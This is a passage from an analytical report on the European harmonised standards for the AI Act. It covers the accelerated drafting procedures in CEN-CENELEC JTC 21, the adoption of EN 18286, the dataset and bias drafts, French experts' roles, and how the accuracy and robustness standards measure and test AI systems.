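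While the group was finishing its draft, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC were meeting to speed up the rest of the programme. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes:

- A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them for information and final comments.
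- A draft that passed its enquiry could go straight to publication without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

Some experts in the working groups raised concerns. The chair of JTC 21, the convenors and the project leaders responded with an implementation plan that, according to ETUC, takes these concerns into account. Neither the concerns nor the plan is public. CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that every draft would still go through a public enquiry.

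That answer is fair on openness but weaker on influence. If AFNOR approves a draft with comments and the committee then skips the formal vote, the comments cannot change the first edition, which providers will probably be using when the high-risk duties begin. A national body that badly wants a clause changed therefore has a reason to vote against the whole draft. The Commission also told the Copenhagen meeting that it would assess every requested standard before the standard goes to enquiry. Together, the two decisions give more influence to people who take part early, which favours countries whose experts can attend often.

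### The vote on EN 18286

EN 18286 almost certainly went through a formal vote, although it could have skipped one. The iTeh Standards catalogue records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June.

The text also changed after the enquiry. The scope in the October 2025 draft covers organisations that provide AI systems, while the later version adds that the standard is primarily for providers of high-risk ones. If the committee had skipped the vote, such changes would have had to wait for the next version, so it may have kept the vote in order to make them. It may also have been bound by a CEN rule that prevents a committee from skipping the vote after a negative assessment, unless it resolves the problem while dealing with the comments.

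AFNOR's votes and comments on this standard and the others in the table do not appear to be public. AFNOR may have requested a small change to this standard's French title, but so may the standards bodies of Belgium, Luxembourg or Switzerland. The draft title called the Act a "loi" (law) and used "gestion de la qualité" for quality management. The later title uses "règlement" (regulation), the correct legal term, and "management de la qualité", the usual phrase in French quality standards.

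Christian Grafenauer, from Germany, is the only person publicly linked to the standard in an official role. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists him as "convenor", the same uncertain label it gives Bezombes.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication by the end of the month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which applied from 14 October. It announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

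The recruitment company can therefore already obtain a presumption that its quality management meets the requirements the standard covers. It has no cited standard yet for judging the risks of its tool or the data behind it, so an authority could have no agreed method for deciding whether the tool discriminates.

### Datasets and bias

In 2024, CEN and CENELEC published the technical report TR 18115, which covers data governance and quality in the European context. Two standards from working group 3, prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias, are to set the requirements.

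ETUC describes the dataset standard as covering design choices, data collection and preparation. The standard also defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. These qualities would not be enough to fix the recruitment tool, so the company would need the bias standard too. The tool's records of past hiring could be correct, in that the clients really did reject those applicants, and still reflect unfair decisions. They could also represent past applicants well, yet contain few women because few applied.

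The bias standard is to define concepts and measures, and set requirements for assessing and treating bias. Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". This wording could cause trouble if the company specifies only that the tool should predict whom its clients would have hired, because marking down career gaps would then follow the specification. The scope also refers to the AI Act, whose Article 10 requires providers to look for bias that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The final text will have to make clear that a provider cannot use its specification to avoid this requirement.

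Both standards were behind schedule in late 2025. ETUC expected working drafts around the turn of the year and noted that the dataset standard needed more contributions. AFNOR's experts could have contributed to it, but there is no public sign that they did. The names of the project leaders are not public. In July 2026 ILNAS still listed both standards as under development, and it is unclear whether either has reached its enquiry.

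### What French companies had asked for

AFNOR and Hub France IA held their workshops in 2022 and 2023, mostly before the Commission made its first request. Hub France IA counted 112 participants at the introductory sessions and 251 at the later ones. These are attendances, so someone who came to four sessions is counted four times, and the number of companies could be much smaller than these totals.

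Companies at the workshops raised concerns about the cost of standards, how hard they are to read, and their overlap with data protection law. The participants had chosen to spend time on AI standards, and one of the organisers was trying to recruit them to spend more. Workshops like these are good at uncovering real problems, but they can't establish how common those problems are. Companies that had never heard of AFNOR probably find standards even harder to use.

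The standards have changed costs little. National bodies still sell them, though staff time is the larger expense. Smith writes that EN 18286 has no separate requirements for small companies, but that its drafters took some care to avoid requirements that would not suit them. The Act already called for quality systems in proportion to the provider's size. EU legislators provided more direct relief. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also simplified documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger ones.

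The results on readability are mixed. The quality draft has no binding references to other standards, so a company can read it without consulting them, and annexes show how it corresponds to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The risk draft is about 70 pages long, with about 15 pages of definitions before the first requirement.

The request about data protection law seems to have had the least effect so far. Neither the risk draft nor the October 2025 quality draft has an annex on how it fits with that law. This matters to the recruitment company, which may need data on applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. Data protection law treats such data as especially sensitive, but the AI Act allows providers to use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The dataset and bias standards would be the natural place to explain what those conditions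 mean in practice, and may yet do so.

In late 2025, AFNOR returned to what keeps people out when it circulated a questionnaire about the obstacles that current and future members of JTC 21 face. It was also preparing training materials for them, with money from the EU agency that supports small companies and innovation. ETUC advertised the questionnaire in its newsletter on AI standards, so the answers will again come mainly from people who already follow the subject.

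## Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must guard against feedback loops, in which the system learns from its own biased outputs. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article gives no metrics or thresholds.

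Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are right on cases that represent its normal use. Robustness is whether that performance holds when the inputs or conditions change. For example, a company might sell a camera system that detects pedestrians in road tunnels and stops the traffic. It would test accuracy by checking how well the system finds people in footage from ordinary days, and robustness by checking whether the system still finds them when the lens is dirty or smoke fills the tunnel.

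### Measuring accuracy

The general requirements on accuracy are to appear in prEN 18229-4, a new part of the trustworthiness framework. According to DIN, the project started on 4 August 2026, the same month the requested standards were due. The group can reuse its work on the accuracy and robustness part previously planned for prEN 18229.

Standards for measuring accuracy in particular kinds of AI are further along. The one for computer vision is prEN 18281. Its enquiry draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part, defines about 40 measures and explains which suit each task.

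As an illustration, suppose the tunnel company's test footage shows 100 people. The system finds 90, misses 10 and raises 30 false alarms over traffic cones and shadows. Three common measures give these results:

- Recall, the share of the people that the system finds, is 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.90.
- Precision, the share of its detections that are people, is 90 / (90 + 30) = 0.75.
- F1, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75), or about 0.82.

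F1 gives a missed person and a false alarm the same weight. In a tunnel, a missed person could die, while a false alarm holds up traffic for a few minutes, so recall matters more. Precision still matters, because if one closure in four is needless, operators may start to ignore the alarms. If the cameras only counted pedestrians, the most useful figure would be the overcount, which is 20% for 120 detections. For a filter that selects videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues put precision first, since losing some suitable videos is better than showing a harmful one.

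The results also depend on what counts as finding someone. The system draws a box around each person, and the tester compares it with a box that a human drew. Typically, the boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. If the tester switches to a stricter rule and 20 of the 90 boxes no longer match, each of those 20 counts as both a missed person and a false alarm. Recall then drops to 0.70 and precision to 0.58 for the same system and footage. This is why prEN 18281 covers the matching procedure as well as the formulas.

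The draft also requires testers to correct for unbalanced data where a measure is sensitive to it. If 99% of the images show an empty tunnel, a system that never detects anyone is right about 99% of them. The draft bases the choice and weight of each measure on the system's use and the consequences of its errors, so the company still has to work out whether a recall of 0.90 is good enough.

Users need to read prEN 18281 together with prEN 18288, which describes the vision tasks, such as detecting objects or following them through a video. The foreword of prEN 18281 mentions the Commission's request, but the copy of prEN 18288 from iTeh Standards does not, so prEN 18288 is probably not meant to give a presumption of conformity. iTeh Standards forecasts publication of prEN 18281 on 3 March 2027, three days after the Commission's request expires, and of prEN 18288 on 30 November 2027, two days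 before the first high-risk duties begin. The vision draft also takes its definitions of precision and recall from a revision of ISO/IEC 4213 that ILNAS still listed as under development in July 2026.

ISO/IEC 23282 does the same for language processing, including translation, speaker recognition and the detection of insults. Many language tasks have more than one right answer. "Your claim was refused" and "They turned down your application" can both be good translations of the same sentence, but a measure that counts shared words would give one a low score if the other were the reference. The contents list in DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026) therefore includes procedures for human evaluation as well as automated measures, while the vision draft defines only automated measures.

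### Testing robustness

Most of the detailed work on robustness is in the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers only neural networks, the type of model behind most modern image and language systems. Part 1 is an overview. Part 2 is on formal methods, which prove mathematically how a network behaves, and Part 3 is on statistical methods, which test it on samples.

A formal proof is easiest to follow on a classifier much simpler than a real network. As an illustration, suppose it takes two sensor readings, x and y, and closes the tunnel if the score 2x − y is above zero. Both readings are 1, so the score is 1 and the tunnel closes. If each reading can be off by up to e, the worst case is that x is too low and y too high:

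2(1 − e) − (1 + e) = 1 − 3e

The score stays above zero for every combination of errors as long as e is below 1/3, so no one has to test the combinations. With an error of 0.4, the score could fall to −0.2 and the tunnel would stay open.

The proof applies only to errors around this one pair of readings. Real networks are far larger, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) says that formal methods can be hard to scale and may be inconclusive. The provider must also describe the disturbance mathematically, which is easy for a sensor error but hard for smoke.

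For smoke, the company could run 3,000 independent trials instead. Suppose the system detects the person every time. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5%. The company can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for the conditions it sampled, so trials in thin smoke would show little about performance in thick smoke. The result also gives little assurance against an attacker, who would look for the rare pattern of clothing that fools the system.

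The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), includes a method that compares performance in normal and disturbed conditions. The provider has to set the largest acceptable drop before the test and justify it. If the tunnel system's recall falls from 0.90 to 0.82 in smoke, the system passes with a limit of 0.10 but fails with a limit of 0.05. A system that finds only half the people whatever the conditions would pass with either limit, because its performance does not drop. A robustness test is therefore of little use without a separate accuracy requirement.

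Providers also have to document whether the conditions they test are inside or outside the system's intended use. One of the draft's examples is a speech recognition system built for German as spoken in Germany. Its intended use includes speech with background noise but not Austrian German. Testing it on Austrian speakers can still show users what would happen if they relied on it in Austria.

### How international work becomes European

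CEN and CENELEC can adopt a finished international document or develop a standard in parallel with ISO/IEC. They adopted Part 1 of the robustness series, a technical report, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). ISO/IEC leads the work on 23282, according to ETUC, and the same text serves as the European draft, prEN ISO/IEC 23282. Parallel development gives AFNOR a vote in both systems, but it also gives countries outside Europe a say, which JTC 21 did not want for the trustworthiness framework.

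Part 2 of the robustness series also seemed to be headed for European adoption. ISO/IEC prepared it with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, which governs cooperation between ISO and CEN. But the European project was only at a preliminary stage in January 2023, and Tamponi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Europe had not adopted the standard. Part 3 may not be headed for European adoption, as DIN lists its draft under the international committee only.

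Both parts could still matter if a European standard refers to them. The obvious candidate is prEN 18229-5, the trustworthiness framework's new part on robustness, which DIN also dates to 4 August 2026. Numalis, a French company that makes software for testing AI, expects the framework's robustness requirements to rely heavily on the ISO/IEC series.

### The French experts

Numalis has an interest in that outcome, because its chief executive, Arnault Ioualalen, is the editor of the whole series. When Part 1 came out in March 2021, Numalis' *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021) described it as the first AI standard "pushed by France". Numalis also calls itself an active member of AFNOR. This is good evidence that a French expert led the work, but the company is describing its own achievements. Its undated page on the series also gives the wrong publication years for Parts 1 and 2 and seems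 to predate the AI Act's entry into force, so it is not enough to establish that Ioualalen was still the editor in 2026. The page describes Ioualalen as a contributor to the trustworthiness framework in JTC 21, not as its leader.

The company specialises in formal methods and says in its slides that "probably" safe is unacceptable in critical applications. A standard that required mathematical proof would help its sales, but the series does not require it. Part 2 treats formal methods as a complement to other methods, and Part 3 covers the statistical alternative.

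Lauriane Aufrant's role is better documented. AI Standards Hub's *Lauriane Aufrant* lists Aufrant as head of standardisation at Inria, the French national institute for digital science. Underline's *Lauriane Aufrant* names Aufrant as project leader for JTC 21's work on language processing. Aufrant's *CEN-CENELEC JTC 21* (2023) already described a roadmap of several language projects. A secondary list of project leaders also names Rania Wazir of Austria, whom Aufrant's profiles do not mention.

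Aufrant also contributes to both vision drafts, according to StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant*. The same profile documents a French contribution to the quality management standard. Aufrant reports pushing, in ballot comments and then in the working group, for a dedicated discussion of small companies' needs. The discussion took place and Aufrant found it useful, although too few small companies were involved. This may partly explain the care given to such companies in EN 18286.

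Nicolas Cubaud (sometimes spelled Cubaude) edits prEN 18281 and leads the project, according to Z/Yen's podcast page *Nicolas Cubaud On Building Trustworthy Computer Vision Systems* (June 2026). Cubaud runs EyeSnap, whose software analyses images for industrial clients, for example to check that workers are wearing protective equipment. The page does not mention AFNOR or any other national body, so Cubaud's membership of the French delegation is plausible but unconfirmed.

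| Document | Latest known stage | Publicly known French role |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18281, evaluating vision | Submitted to enquiry in March 2026 | Cubaud is editor, but the national body is unconfirmed |
| prEN 18288, vision tasks | Submitted to enquiry in April 2026 | Aufrant contributes |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282, evaluating language | German draft issued in September 2026 | Aufrant is project leader |
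| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | Project began in August 2026 | Bezombes and Panai listed as "convenor" |
| prEN 18229-5, robustness | Project began in August 2026 | None known, though Ioualalen contributed to the framework |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, overview | Published in 2021, adopted in Europe in 2023 | Ioualalen was editor |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods | Published in 2023, no known European adoption | Ioualalen was editor |
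| ISO/IEC 24029-3, statistical methods | Vote on the draft closed in April 2026 | Ioualalen named as editor, date unclear |

### Are general standards specific enough?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the current and planned robustness standards do not meet the Commission's 2023 request, which calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, with provisions for particular fields where relevant. Where a standard cannot cover every use, it should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can do this, because a provider cannot test for robustness without deciding which aspect of performance must be maintained and against what.

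They compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other, which detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, was trained on images from a Chinese hospital and tested on American ones. Each test would have missed the problem that the other was designed to find.

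The paper proposes several layers of standards. General standards would set shared terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the likely disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also keep a repository of tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions to it between official updates.

The draft of Part 3 partly answers this criticism. It requires providers to specify the disturbances and justify their thresholds before testing. However, it doesn't list the disturbances to expect in each field, and a credit-scoring tool built on decision trees would fall outside its scope. The vision and language standards are more specific than a general framework, but they are organised by task. Finding a person in a tunnel and finding a tumour in a scan can both be object detection, with very different acceptable error rates.

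The case for general standards is partly practical. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. Fewer documents are easier to write and maintain, and JTC 21 has struggled to find people even for the general standards. An undated call in StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* describes the group as "urgently looking for experts". Aufrant notes that too many standards could overwhelm small companies, but that gaps in coverage could leave some of them unable to comply. A system built mainly on sector-specific standards would leave a gap in any sector that lacked one.

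A general standard can also set the procedure and leave the thresholds to experts in each field. This is reasonable for medical devices, which already have specialised standards and regulators, but less so for recruitment or welfare, where there may be no equivalent body to set a threshold. The provider would then choose its own, as it largely does for acceptable risk under Article 9. If JTC 21 can write only a few standards for specific fields, they would help most in recruitment and welfare.
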